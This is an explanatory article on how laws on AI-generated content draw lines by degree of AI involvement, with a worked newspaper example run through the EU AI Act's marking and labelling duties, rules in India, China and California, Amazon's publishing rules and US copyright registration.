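# Regulation by degree of AI involvement and its boundary cases

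## Why rules about AI need a line, and what a line does

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only when AI was involved in a particular way. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires publishers to disclose certain AI-generated text, and it puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. AI involvement comes in degrees, but a legal duty normally either applies or does not, so legislators have to decide how much involvement triggers the duty.

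The amount of AI work in a news article can range from none to nearly all, with no obvious point at which AI takes over. Suppose a reporter types up a town council's vote to close a library without using AI. She could then run a spell-checker that fixes four words, or have an AI system translate the report into Spanish, paraphrase it sentence by sentence, or cut it to an eighty-word summary. Instead of typing the report herself, she could also give the AI system the council's minutes, let it write the report, and then correct two names and a figure by hand.

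Researchers who build detectors, meaning software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it, have begun to treat AI involvement as a scale. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) sorts text into four classes: human-written, low AI involvement, high AI involvement and fully AI-generated. Involvement counts as high when AI restructures and re-expresses a text rather than only editing its surface. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses a detection model called EditLens, which gives each text a score between 0 and 1. A text counts as human below 0.16, as edited from 0.16 to 0.63, and as AI-generated above 0.63, so texts scoring 0.62 and 0.64 get different labels even though they are nearly alike. The researchers chose these cut-offs because they sorted 3,000 test texts most accurately. That is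 a sensible way to set up a detector, but it gives lawmakers no reason to draw a legal line in the same places.

A rule's *trigger* is the fact that makes its duties apply, such as "AI wrote it" or "training took more than 10^25 operations". A *boundary case* is one that the trigger does not clearly put inside or outside the rule. Such cases are common in journalism. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a commercial detector over 186,507 articles that American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It labelled 5.2% AI-generated and about 4% (some 7,400) mixed, meaning that parts read as human and parts as AI. Among 44,803 opinion pieces in three national papers, mixed articles outnumbered AI-generated ones by nearly eight to one. These figures are a detector's estimates, and the researchers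 could not tell what AI had done in the mixed articles.

### Five kinds of trigger

Triggers differ in what they measure, and the AI Act alone contains an example of each main kind. Four of these examples are in Article 50, whose duties the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain.

The simplest trigger for a rule is whether somebody used a tool. A shop that runs emotion-recognition software on its customers must tell them, however little it does with the results. Another trigger is how much the tool changed the content. Providers, the parties that supply AI systems, must ensure that the output of generative systems carries a machine-readable mark, but this duty does not apply where the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input.

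Other provisions of the Act depend on the effect on people. A deep fake is AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles real things and would falsely appear authentic. The deployer (the party that uses the system professionally) must disclose that AI made or altered it. Using AI to change one word in a recording of a mayor could make it a deep fake, while a wholly synthetic cartoon that nobody would take for real is not one. For text on matters of public interest, the human contribution also counts. The deployer need not disclose AI's part if the text went through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

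The remaining kind of trigger depends on the amount of computation used to train a model, regardless of its output. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The newspaper never meets this trigger, but the company that trained the model behind its drafts may.

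A case that is doubtful under one trigger can be easy under another. If a rule depends on whether an AI tool was used, the spell-checked report is doubtful, because the answer depends on how the spell-checker works and the reporter may not know. If the rule depends on how much the tool changed, the same report is easy, since the European Commission gives spelling and grammar correction as its example of exempt standard editing. The machine draft with three corrections is easy under the first trigger, because she clearly used AI, but doubtful under a rule that depends on human review, because three corrections may not amount to review.

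The versions cannot even be put in a single order. Measured by words replaced, the translation has more AI in it than the summary, which may reuse the reporter's own phrases. But the summary has more if the measure is who decided what the reader learns, because the machine chose which facts to drop and the translator dropped none. *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality* (2021) makes a general version of this argument about legal categories. Giving sixty per cent of the treatment due to an X to something sixty per cent of the way to being an X works only if in-between cases can at least roughly be ranked by how much of an X they are. The article argues that they generally cannot, and that courts therefore treat a thing either as an X or as a non-X.

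### Catching too much and too little

Any line will misclassify some cases. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, takes the standard terms for these errors from the literature on regulation. A definition is *over-inclusive* if it covers cases that don't need regulating given the regulation's objective, and *under-inclusive* if it leaves out cases it should have covered. A duty to label every article that any AI tool touched would be over-inclusive, since it would apply to a report that was only spell-checked. If the duty applied only to articles that no human touched, it would be under-inclusive, since a machine draft would need no label once a person had corrected one name in it.

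Schuett argues against using the term "AI" to define the scope of a law. He surveys definitions from computer scientists, lawyers and governments and finds them too broad and often too narrow as well. For example, "able to achieve goals in the world" covers harmless game-playing programs but excludes a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goals. He proposes defining a law's scope by the particular techniques, applications and capabilities that create risk. That would fix some of these mismatches, but a law about "facial recognition" or "synthetic voices" would still have to specify how much of either is enough for it to apply.

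Both kinds of error exist only relative to a purpose. In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, a legal theorist's article mostly about criminal law, Kolber (2021) imagines a hundred women lined up by height and a person who must mark where the "tall" ones begin, without knowing whether tall means able to reach a shelf or able to play professional basketball. No answer is better than another until someone supplies the purpose. Similarly, the translated library report belongs inside the rule if labels exist to warn readers about machine errors, because machine translation can get a figure or a negation wrong, but outside it if they exist to tell readers whose judgement selected the facts. The purposes the Commission gives for Article 50 range from preventing fraud and impersonation to protecting trust in the "information ecosystem", and they do not all put the translation on the same side of the line.

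### Who pays for the doubt

Legislators can also choose how much of the line to draw in advance. "Greater than 10^25" is a rule, and "does not substantially alter" is a standard. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the classic economic treatment, distinguishes the two by timing. A rule gets its content before people act, while a standard gets its content only afterwards, when a court or agency applies it to what they did.

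The timing determines who does the work of deciding what the law requires. A rule is harder to write, because the legislator must work out the answer for cases that have not yet arisen, but people can then look the answer up easily and are more likely to act on it. A standard is easier to enact, but the publisher must guess, or pay a lawyer to guess, what "substantially" will turn out to mean, and the authority must settle the question case by case. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often, since drafting a rule once settles many decisions. Newsrooms edit articles every hour, which favours a rule, but AI changes quickly, which favours a standard because a precise figure goes out of date. Article 51 attempts to combine the two approaches by fixing a number and obliging the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes this necessary.

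*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. A rule could be detailed enough to give separate answers for spell-checking, translation, paraphrase and summary, and a court could apply a standard that distinguishes only between AI and no AI. Over-inclusion comes from too little detail, regardless of when the law gets its content.

Regulators can also clarify a rule after it becomes law but before its duties apply. The AI Act, which uses the words "standard editing", entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission published draft guidelines on the meaning of those words for consultation, then issued the final version on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duties began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Firms that had to design marking systems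 therefore bore most of the uncertainty for nearly two years, and they still bear some of it for editing tools that do more than correct spelling but less than rewrite text.

### The notch

A line also changes what people do. Economists call a point at which a duty or cost starts all at once a *notch*. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, gives a US income tax example. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim a credit of 50% on up to $2,000 of retirement savings, worth up to $1,000. At $30,001 the rate fell to 20% and the maximum credit to $400, so one more dollar of income could cost them $600. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes notches from kinks, where only the slope changes, as when a higher tax rate applies only to income above a threshold. A kink reduces the reward for going further, while a notch can leave people worse off for going slightly further.

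An actor stops below the line whenever *g*, its gain from crossing, is less than *F*, the cost of the duty that begins there. In an invented example, a news site must label its AI-drafted articles and keep records of them once AI drafts more than 20% of its output. Complying costs €40,000 a year whatever the site's size.

| Firm | AI share it would choose with no rule | Gain *g* from passing 20% | *g* − *F* | What it does |
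|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local paper | 30% | €12,000 | −€28,000 | Stops at 20% |
| Regional chain | 60% | €35,000 | −€5,000 | Stops at 20% |
| National site | 100% | €120,000 | +€80,000 | Crosses and complies |

The local paper and the regional chain wanted very different amounts of AI, but both end up at 20%, and neither labels anything. With many such firms, AI shares would cluster at the line, with a gap just above it. If the regulator simplified the paperwork and *F* fell to €30,000, the chain would cross the line because it would be €5,000 better off, and its readers would get labels.

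If the lump sum were replaced with a duty of €500 for each percentage point above 20, the national site would still pay €40,000. The local paper would pay €5,000 at its preferred share and keep €7,000 of its gain, and the chain would pay €20,000 and keep €15,000. All three would cross the line. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) compares a smooth relationship like this to a dimmer switch, where a gradual turn of the knob gives a gradual change in the light. Kolber argues that lines may be unavoidable, but their effects need not be so dramatic.

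A smooth rule requires someone to measure AI involvement to the nearest point, and it doesn't suit a yes-or-no outcome such as whether an article carries a label. Slemrod concludes that notches are worse for welfare than smooth schedules unless we account for administrative cost and salience (how easily people notice and understand the rule). For AI rules, those two factors may be the main reasons to use a notch.

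In practice, firms do respond to notches. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) describes a study of American companies near three disclosure thresholds, at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million of public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Companies bunch just below these thresholds. A company is indifferent between bunching and crossing when *g* equals *F*, so researchers can use the number of companies that bunch to estimate what the regulation costs. When a rule depends on a characteristic rather than a quantity, firms redesign the product. Slemrod recounts how Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, and the market soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats. None of this evidence comes from AI rules, and shares of AI work are harder to observe than a company's market value. But it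 is easy to imagine a similar response to an AI rule, in which an editor opens an AI draft, glances at it and approves it so that it counts as human-reviewed.

Staying below the line is not always a failure of the rule. In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, Kaplow (2017) models firms whose output is harmful, and more harmful per unit when they are exempt. He shows that their incentive to shrink into the exemption can be too weak as well as too strong. In the invented example, suppose the regional chain publishes 1,000 articles a year, and would publish 600 labelled AI articles if it were above the line or 200 unlabelled ones if it stayed below. Leaving aside the chain's own gains and costs, readers are better off with the chain above the line only if an unlabelled AI article does more than three times the harm of a labelled one. Whether it does depends on how much labels reduce the harm,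 which is an empirical question.

Three kinds of rules draw such lines, each emphasizing different triggers. Labelling rules cover content and depend mainly on how much AI changed it and what a person did afterwards. Rules on automated decisions cover choices about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. California and Colorado regulate "automated decision-making technology", software whose output makes or helps make such decisions, and the hard cases there concern the human who signs off. Compute thresholds apply to model developers and depend on a count of operations, which is harder to apply than it sounds because someone has to decide which operations to include.

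## Where editing ends and generation begins in labelling laws

Labelling laws for AI-made content in the European Union, China, India and California separate editing from generation by the kind of change made, not by a percentage. They describe those changes differently, so an edited photograph can need a label in one place but not in another.

The EU AI Act draws the line between editing and generation separately for two duties. Article 50(2) requires providers to add a hidden machine-readable mark to AI output, and Article 50(4) requires deployers to put a public label on deep fakes and some text. Breaching either duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

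### The hidden mark and its exceptions

The European Commission reads the marking duty broadly, to cover both content that a system creates from a prompt and existing content that a system alters, whoever made the original. Content that mixes human-made and AI-made material still qualifies as synthetic. The Commission sets no minimum share of AI-made material, so a single AI-written paragraph in the reporter's library article is enough for the duty to apply.

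The exceptions for standard editing and for changes that do not substantially alter the input narrow the labelling duty. The Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Small edits for grammar, readability, layout or accessibility qualify. Editing is no longer standard when it materially changes the content's meaning, style or intent. Whether an alteration is substantial depends on the format, the type of media, the style and the effect on meaning, and the Commission expects a case-by-case assessment.

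Both exceptions depend on how a tool is used, not on which tool it is. A chatbot's provider must mark an article that the chatbot has rewritten, but not one in which it has only corrected the spelling. A provider that wants to use the exceptions therefore has to sort large volumes of output automatically, using a test that depends on the facts of each case. Marking everything would be simpler, but the mark would then no longer distinguish a generated article from a proofread one.

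The Commission gives two lists of examples, which fall into rough pairs.

| Content | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting grammar and spelling, minor polishing, translation | Summaries; rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Objects and backgrounds | Removing dust spots; deleting or obscuring a background | Removing, replacing or inserting objects or people so that the meaning changes |
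| Faces and bodies | Removing red-eye; blurring a face | Swapping a face; changing body shape or skin colour |
| Colour and light | Minor colour correction; colouring a black-and-white photograph | Extreme changes that alter the message |
| Sound | Noise reduction; transcription | Realistic speech in a particular person's voice |

Whether the meaning is preserved explains these pairs better than the number of words replaced, which cannot explain why translation is exempt and summaries are not. But the Commission attaches no accuracy condition to its translation example, although a mistranslation can change the meaning as much as any rewrite.

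Some of the exempt edits also add new content, such as invented colours in an old photograph or an invented part of the scene when pixels are filled in to fit a wider screen. These edits do not fit easily with the idea that standard editing generates nothing new, so they are presumably exempt because they do not change the image's meaning.

The guidelines are least clear about the paraphrased library report. Under the general explanation, a material change that affects "meaning, style or intent" goes beyond standard editing. But the example of rewriting that needs a mark changes "style, structure and meaning". A sentence-by-sentence paraphrase may change the style thoroughly while keeping the structure and every fact, so it needs a mark under the general explanation but perhaps not if all three elements in the example must change. "Minor stylistic polishing" is exempt on either reading, which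 leaves the provider to decide when polishing stops being minor.

A translation can fall under one of the two EU duties but not the other. Among its examples under Article 50(4), the Commission lists an AI-supported translation that needs no public label because a person reviewed it, which implies that an unreviewed translation can need one. A newspaper that publishes the Spanish version of the library report unchecked therefore probably has to label it, even though the provider of the translation tool did not have to mark it.

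Other content falls outside the marking duty no matter how much of it AI made. The Commission excludes source code, including its comments, because code is meant for computers to run and the duty exists to help people recognise synthetic content. It also excludes single words, image captions, messages that pass only between machines, and playlists that merely arrange existing songs. Strictly technical output that stays inside a company can also be exempt if only a limited group of professionals will see it and the company has safeguards against leaks. An AI summary of a single newspaper column, by contrast, needs a mark.

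The law may require a mark that is hard to apply. The EU's code of practice on marking and labelling, discussed below, treats text of fewer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) as too short for a reliable watermark in many cases. The eighty-word library summary is on the "mark needed" list, but it would be little more than 100 tokens long, so a watermark in its wording might not work.

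### When an altered picture becomes a deep fake

Whether images, audio and video need a public label depends on the definition of a deep fake, which the Commission divides into four criteria, and content must meet all four. It must resemble its subject appreciably, which means a high level of similarity but not an exact copy. The subject must be a person, object, place, entity or event, where "entity" means an animal or other living thing. The subject must also be "existing", and the content must falsely appear to someone to be authentic or truthful.

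The Commission reads the word "existing" broadly, to include subjects that could plausibly exist or could have existed, because realistic pictures of them can deceive people as well as pictures of real subjects can. A realistic picture of an invented woman outside an invented library can therefore be a deep fake. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deep fake, and neither is an advertisement in which mice argue about cheese.

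The guidelines separate authenticity from truthfulness. Content is authentic if it comes from the source or process it seems to come from, and truthful if what it shows is factually correct. A cloned voice reading accurate news is therefore truthful but falsely appears authentic. The Commission's examples include a podcast that uses AI copies of its regular presenters' voices.

The test is whether the content would mislead, regardless of the deployer's intentions. The deployer has to consider everyone it can reasonably expect to see the content, not just an average viewer. That includes children, elderly people and others who know little about AI, and it may be enough that the content would deceive some of them. A company that shows a video only to subscribers need not assume that the whole public will see it.

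These criteria leave room for minor edits. The Commission's examples include removing a passer-by from the background, correcting colours and reducing noise, none of which would normally affect whether a viewer takes the picture as authentic. The Commission treats journalism more strictly, presumably because readers take a news photograph as evidence of what was there. Substantial AI editing of background details in a news photograph may make it a deep fake if the editing goes beyond standard technical and editorial practice. Removing a passer-by may therefore be a problem in a news photograph even if it is harmless in a holiday brochure.

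Film raises the question of which elements are essential to the audience. The Commission does not expect AI-made backgrounds and special effects to make a film a deep fake, and gives the example of real actors performing in front of an AI-generated prairie. De-aged actors and digital replicas of dead ones are different because the AI has changed the performance itself. If a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer may disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for example in the opening credits rather than with a label across the screen.

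In advertising, the line depends on what the seller is offering. A real car on an AI-generated mountain road is not a deep fake, provided the advertisement is unlikely to mislead buyers about the car. If AI makes the car look better than it is, the picture can be a deep fake. But it isn't always obvious which part of a picture is the product. The law firm Philip Lee's examples of content for the EU's "partially modified" icon include a photograph of an empty apartment to which AI has added furniture. The landlord may regard the furniture as background, but a tenant might think it comes with the apartment.

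The hidden mark is required on much more content than the public label. For example, an AI-generated cartoon of a historical event needs the mark because it is synthetic, but it doesn't need a deep-fake label because nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

### The two categories that the code of practice dropped

The guidelines explain what the law means, and a separate, voluntary code of practice sets out how firms can comply with it. Six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office drafted the code, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. In the first draft, they tried to distinguish degrees of AI involvement.

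In *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025) asked deployers to sort all content that needed a public label into two categories. "Fully AI-generated" meant content that a system produced autonomously without any authentic human-authored material, such as a video made from a prompt. "AI-assisted" meant content with both human and AI involvement, where the AI affected meaning, factual accuracy, emotional tone or anything else that might falsely appear authentic. For text, the AI had to have a substantial impact on the content. Deployers were to show the category in the icon.

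The draft's examples of AI-assisted content went far beyond light help. They included replaced faces and voices, beauty filters that change a person's apparent age, AI rewriting or summarising of human text, and small changes with large effects, such as noise removal that makes an interviewee seem to be somewhere else. Most people would take "AI-assisted" to mean work done mainly by a person, but the draft would have given a video in which AI had replaced the speaker's face the same label as an article that AI had tightened.

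The two categories also didn't divide the library articles very well. The machine draft was based on council minutes written by people, so it could count as AI "summarising human-created text" and therefore as AI-assisted. The eighty-word summary of the reporter's own article would be AI-assisted too, although she had investigated and written that story herself and had only corrected two names and a figure in the machine draft.

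The draft was also unclear about what the categories were for. It described them both as a way to label content already covered by Article 50(4) and as guidance on which content the article covered. A light edit that fitted neither category might need no label, or the list of examples might be incomplete.

The drafters "completely removed" the two categories from the second draft in March 2026, according to the European Commission's notice *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), which describes the revised code as simpler, more flexible and less of a burden. *EU AI Act* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, describes the change as a move from a common taxonomy to labelling requirements. Neither the notice nor the drafters gave a reason specific to the two categories.

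In the introduction to *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explain that they made elements of the first draft voluntary where these went beyond the Act. That general reason fits here. Article 50(4) requires a deployer to disclose that content is "artificially generated or manipulated", but not which of the two applies, or to what extent. A compulsory choice between two categories would have added to that duty. The drafters also left questions about the scope of definitions and exceptions to the Commission's guidelines.

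Industry had pressed in the same direction. Google, commenting on the second draft, complained that the first had been too prescriptive and had introduced requirements with no basis in the Act. This criticism covered the whole draft and doesn't show that Google objected to the categories in particular. Clifford Chance's *Making AI transparency work* raises a different concern, that the code could lead to broad labelling which treats harmless synthetic content like deceptive content. Dropping the categories did not address this concern.

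*What Counts as AI-Generated?*, from the newsletter aicentral, argues less charitably that the Commission tried and failed to define the most important boundary in the regime, then removed the definition because it did not work. The overlapping categories in the first draft make this plausible. But those categories came from independent experts, and in its July guidelines the Commission did publish examples of where editing ends. Nobody replaced the attempt to make deployers tell the public how much AI had contributed.

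The second draft also required less information about the process. The first draft required hidden metadata to record the type of operation the AI performed, such as prompting, editing or generation. The second required it to record only whether the content was AI-generated or AI-manipulated, and made the fuller history optional. WITNESS (2026), a human-rights group that works on video evidence, objected that the drafters had confused information about tools with information about people. It argued that a record of the tools, models, operations and their order should be compulsory. Such a record could show a reader that AI had removed a passer-by, rather than only that AI had "manipulated" the picture.

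The final code restored the distinction between generated and modified content as an option. *CoP Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), published on 10 June, provides three free icons. One shows only the letters "AI", another adds "GENERATED" for fully AI-generated content, and the last adds "MODIFIED" for content that AI has partly changed. The extra words were included because icons with a text label did significantly better on noticeability and clarity than icons without one in user tests in several EU countries. Deployers may use the plain icon or an equivalent label of their own. The code encourages them, but does not require them, to state whether AI generated or modified the content and what it changed.

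Even the optional words leave a gap. PayTechLaw's *AI Act* guide to the icons reserves "GENERATED" for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from prompting, and "MODIFIED" for human-made content that AI has partly changed. Neither covers the reverse case, a machine draft that a person has partly changed, so the reporter's corrected draft fits only the plain "AI" icon.

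According to NEMO's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have recognised the voluntary code as an appropriate way to show compliance. For firms that sign, the authorities will focus on whether they follow it. Other firms must show compliance by other means, but the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the code's, which gives it some influence on non-signatories too.

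The EU duties began on 2 August 2026, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The marking duty now covers both old and new systems. Deployers got no extra time to add public labels, but they need not label deep fakes made before 2 August or text published before then. Text that AI wrote before 2 August still needs a label if it is first published on or after that date, unless it went through human review.

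### India, China and California

India's rule starts from how the result looks. The government amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, effective 20 February. The amendments cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual material created or altered by computer that appears real and depicts a person or event in a way viewers are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. Services that offer tools for making such material must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask uploaders to declare such material.

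The definition does not cover text. An October 2025 draft covered any information that reasonably appeared authentic and required labels to fill at least a tenth of an image. The final version dropped both provisions. It also excludes routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction, compression and transcription, as long as the edit does not materially alter or misrepresent the substance, context or meaning of the original.

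India and the EU both consider meaning when distinguishing editing from generation. India also considers good faith, whereas the deployer's intentions are irrelevant to the EU's deep-fake test. India's definition covers depictions of people and events, while the EU's also covers objects and places. A realistic AI picture of an empty reading room that never existed could therefore be a deep fake in the EU but arguably fall outside the Indian rule.

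China's approach depends much less on the individual edit. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require two independent labels. The hidden one goes into the metadata of every file of generated content, including text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. The measures have no exception for standard editing. They build on China's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", which require hidden identifiers on content that a service has generated or edited. The techniques covered by those rules include image enhancement, image restoration and changes of writing style. A retouched photograph that needs no mark in the EU can therefore need a hidden label in China.

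The visible label is narrower, applying to services that could confuse or mislead the public. The 2022 rules list these by type, including chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, voice cloning, face swapping, realistic virtual scenes, and other services that generate content or significantly alter it. The provider adds the label by default, but may supply an unlabelled version to a user who asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months. Because most of the list concerns what a service does, the provider can usually decide about labels once for the whole service instead of for every output, though this means some harmless output gets a label.

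California's *AI Transparency Act* of 2024 covers only images, video and audio from generative systems with more than a million monthly users. The provider must let users add a visible disclosure to content that its system created or altered. It must also put a hidden disclosure, which names the provider and the system where feasible, in content that the system created. The Act contains no exception for minor edits and no test of whether the content might deceive, so the provider must offer the visible disclosure even to a user who has only brightened a photograph. It is less clear whether the system "created" the brightened photograph, which would make the hidden disclosure compulsory.

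The California legislature amended the Act in October 2025 and moved its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's duties began. Starting in 2027, large online platforms must also let users see provenance data. Duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices start in 2028.

### The library report and a photograph under three laws

Suppose the library report runs with a photograph of the building's front door. The picture editor used an AI tool to brighten it and remove a man walking past. The table shows how the EU, Indian and Chinese rules apply to the photograph and to each version of the article. In the column for the EU's public label, the entries for the article are for text that nobody reviewed after the AI worked on it, because human review can remove the duty to label.

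| Version | EU hidden mark | EU public label | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checked, four words fixed | No | Probably not | Outside: text | Doubtful; depends on whether the checker uses generative AI |
| Translated into Spanish | No | Probably | Outside: text | Hidden: yes, in a file. Visible: probably |
| Paraphrased sentence by sentence | Depends on change of style and meaning | Probably | Outside: text | Hidden: yes, in a file. Visible: yes |
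| Cut to eighty words | Yes | Yes | Outside: text | Hidden: yes, in a file. Visible: yes |
| Machine draft, three corrections | Yes | Yes | Outside: text | Hidden: yes, in a file. Visible: yes |
| Photograph, brightened, man removed | Only if the removal changes the meaning | Probably not, if within normal editorial practice | Excluded if in good faith and not material | Hidden: yes. Visible: only if the change is significant |

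The summary is the clearest EU case, because the Commission gives almost the same example, an AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. The spell-checked version is less certain than it looks, because the standard-editing exception belongs to Article 50(2) and the guidelines provide no equivalent for published text under Article 50(4). It would be strange to require a public label for four corrected spellings when the tool's provider need not even add a hidden mark, but that argument rests on common sense rather than the wording.

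The tests leave the most to judgement in the case of the photograph. If the man was a stranger on his way to work, removing him probably makes no important difference. If he was carrying a placard against the closure, removing him makes it look as if nobody was protesting. In the EU, the provider would then have to mark the picture, and the newspaper would probably have to label it. The Indian exclusion would no longer apply, because the edit misrepresents the context, and the Chinese provider would have a much stronger reason to add a visible label.

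The editing tool performs the same operation in both cases, and its provider does not know which story the photograph will illustrate. The picture editor knows, but she is not responsible for the EU's hidden mark. Article 50(2) therefore assigns a judgement about meaning to the party that knows least about the context. The deep-fake test assigns a similar judgement to the deployer, who knows how the picture will appear and its likely audience, but also has more reason to conclude that it needs no label.

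## What later human work does to an AI draft

If the newspaper publishes the machine draft of the library report unchecked, it has to tell its EU readers that AI wrote it. If an editor first checks the draft against the council's minutes or rewrites it completely, whether the article's status changes depends on the rule. In the EU, a proper review ends the duty to label. Under Amazon's rules for self-published books, a text that AI drafted remains "AI-generated" however heavily the author edits it. US copyright law treats the human parts of a work differently from the machine parts.

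### Review that ends the duty to label

The EU exemption applies only to the Article 50(4) duty to disclose AI use in text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Those matters range from politics and public health to cultural developments that people might debate, so a library closure clearly qualifies. An AI-written fantasy novel falls outside the duty and needs no label, even if nobody has checked it.

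The exemption requires human review or editorial control, and someone who holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance, including at least fact-checking, by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it. Correcting spelling and grammar is not enough, and neither is an automated check, an editorial policy that exists only on paper, or a quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the content. In one of the Commission's examples, a site must still label articles that a second AI system reviews and edits before a human checks the grammar.

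The reviewer does not have to change anything. An editor who checks every figure in the machine draft has done enough even if she finds no mistakes. Rewriting every sentence for rhythm without checking any facts is not enough, although the published article then contains far more of the editor's own words. The machine draft with three corrections may therefore count as reviewed or not, depending on how the reporter found the mistakes. She reviewed it if she compared the whole draft with the minutes and found two wrong names and a wrong figure, but not if she happened to notice them while skimming, even though the published articles would be identical.

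The exemption makes sense if the label is meant to warn readers about unchecked machine errors. It makes less sense if the label is meant to tell them whether a machine wrote the text, because an exempt article can consist entirely of the machine's wording.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission wants the responsible party's identity and contact details to be easy to find, for example in a website's legal information. Publishers outside the media can use the exemption too. The Commission's examples include a listed company whose compliance staff review an AI-generated sustainability report, and a public agency whose official approves an AI-written safety warning.

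Self-publishing is a harder case. According to the Commission, an AI-generated book on climate change does not qualify if neither a competent person nor the e-commerce platform that sells it has reviewed it. This seems to let an author who knows the subject review her own book, even though she has an obvious reason to be lenient, since the guidelines do not require the reviewer to be independent of the person who prompted the AI.

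Any substantive use of AI after the editor has signed off cancels the exemption. The Commission mentions modifying, supplementing and reformulating the text. If the editor approves the library report and the web team then uses AI to shorten it for phones, the short version needs its own review or a label. An AI spell-check after sign-off is presumably not substantive, but the guidelines do not specify a threshold. Publishers may lose the exemption without realising it, because they usually produce headlines, summaries and versions for other formats last.

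The exemption does not extend to images, so a newspaper must disclose a deep fake even if its editors reviewed it carefully. The exemption also does not affect the provider's hidden mark. A reviewed article can therefore lawfully appear without a label while its text still carries a watermark that identifies it as AI-made.

### Editing that changes nothing

Authors who publish their own books through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) service must tell Amazon about AI-generated text, images (including the cover) or translations when they publish a new book or republish an edited one. Cader (2023) reported the new rule that September in *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content*.

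Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* treat content as AI-generated if an AI tool created it, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Content is AI-assisted if the author created it and used AI to edit, refine, error-check or otherwise improve it, or if the author used AI to brainstorm but wrote the text or made the images themselves. Authors do not have to declare AI-assisted content.

The category therefore depends on whether a person or AI produced the first version, regardless of later changes. An author who has AI draft a chapter and then replaces nine-tenths of the words must declare AI use. An author who writes a chapter and lets AI polish it until nine-tenths of the words are the AI's arguably need not, because Amazon sets no upper limit on how much AI can refine and improve an author's text.

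Classifying a text by who wrote its first draft is practical because authors know who wrote it, nobody has to measure the edits, and heavy editing doesn't exempt a machine draft. It is harder to tell whether an author edited the draft or only took ideas from it. An author who reads the machine's chapter, closes the file and writes her own version has probably only brainstormed with AI. If she keeps the file open and replaces the sentences one at a time, she has edited AI-generated text, even if the resulting chapter is similar.

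Amazon's definition of AI-generated content includes translations, but its definition of AI-assisted content covers only text and images. A novelist who wrote every word of her book must therefore declare the Spanish edition if AI translated it, even if she corrected the translation line by line. The EU would not even require the translation tool's provider to add a hidden mark.

Amazon also once required authors to review and edit AI output, for example to confirm that the tool had not drawn on copyrighted works, according to the earlier wording reproduced in *Amazon KDP AI content guidelines*. The current version only makes them responsible for verifying that the content follows Amazon's rules. Editing did not change the content's category under either version. Authors make the declaration to Amazon, and the guidelines do not require them to tell readers anything.

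### Copyright, part by part

US copyright protects a work from its creation, even without registration. But a registration certificate creates a legal presumption that the copyright is valid and that the facts in the certificate are correct. In March 2023, the Copyright Office issued guidance on registering works that contain AI-generated material, according to the Congressional Research Service.

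According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), applicants must identify and exclude any material they cannot claim if the work contains more than a *de minimis* (trivial) amount of it. A brief description is enough, such as "new artwork" for the part the applicant claims and "some preexisting material" for the rest. This duty to disclose is older than generative AI and also covers public-domain material, other people's work and samples in a sound recording. The certificate then covers only what the applicant created.

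In a January 2025 report, the Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over current systems to make them authors of the output. It said people can still claim copyright in their own text or drawing if it remains perceptible in the result, in creative changes they make to the output, and in a creative selection and arrangement of AI-made material. The Office decides case by case whether a contribution is sufficient.

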